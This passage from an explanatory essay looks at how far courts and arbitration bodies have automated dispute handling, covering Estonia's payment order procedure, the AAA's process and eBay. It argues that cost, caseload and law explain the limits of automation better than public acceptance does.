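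Estonia has recently automated less. New payment order cases fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 47,000 to 31,120. Kõve explains that many consumer credit claims dropped out of the procedure because practice changed, and that they now add to the ordinary caseload. Borrowers can have defences to these claims that they do not know about, such as an unfair contract term, even though the claims seem ideal for automation because they are typically small and similar.

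### Why automation stops where it does

The surveys suggest that automation should go furthest in cases that are low in value, governed by clear rules and uncontested. The real systems fit the last of these conditions best. The value need not be trivial, since Estonia's limit of 8,000 euros is ten times the painter's bill and a large sum for most households. Alimony is a family matter, but the court handles it the same way as a phone bill if nobody disputes it. When the parties disagree, a human takes over the case in Estonia, and a human issues the award in the AAA's procedure.

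Automation started with tasks that were technically easy. In 2006, software could prepare an order from the boxes on a form but could not interpret an email about a wall. Technical difficulty does not explain why courts have gone little further since then. In one experiment, GPT-5 applied the law more accurately than federal judges, yet Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy observe in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that most courts still avoid AI-based decisions. The Scottish courts service, for example, is not considering AI for judicial decisions.

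Cost and caseload explain which tasks courts and companies automate. Payment orders made up about 45 percent of the civil cases and payment order applications that reached Estonia's district courts in 2025, so a small saving on each adds up. The AAA also chose a type of dispute it handles often. The online marketplace eBay had earlier built a partly automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers who lived far apart, because going to court over small sums was impractical, as Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe.

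The law mostly determines where automation must stop. China forbids AI to decide cases, which is consistent with the order of work in Shenzhen. The AAA has a human issue every award, and lawyers still worry about enforcement. Legal practice also seems the most likely reason for the fall in Estonian payment orders, since the software did not get worse at preparing them.

Public acceptance is the least supported explanation for how far courts have automated. Estonia introduced its procedure more than a decade before researchers began asking people about robot judges. British courts are adopting AI summaries even though people in an experiment thought them unfair. Acceptance may still have an indirect effect, because legislators and senior judges consider what the public will tolerate when they write the rules. Kõve suggested in 2020 that AI might one day fully handle standard matters that require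 no discretion, with people involved only in disputes and appeals. Estonia's plan for its courts up to 2030 is more cautious. It would let AI manage simpler procedures and help draft decisions, but judges would keep final responsibility.
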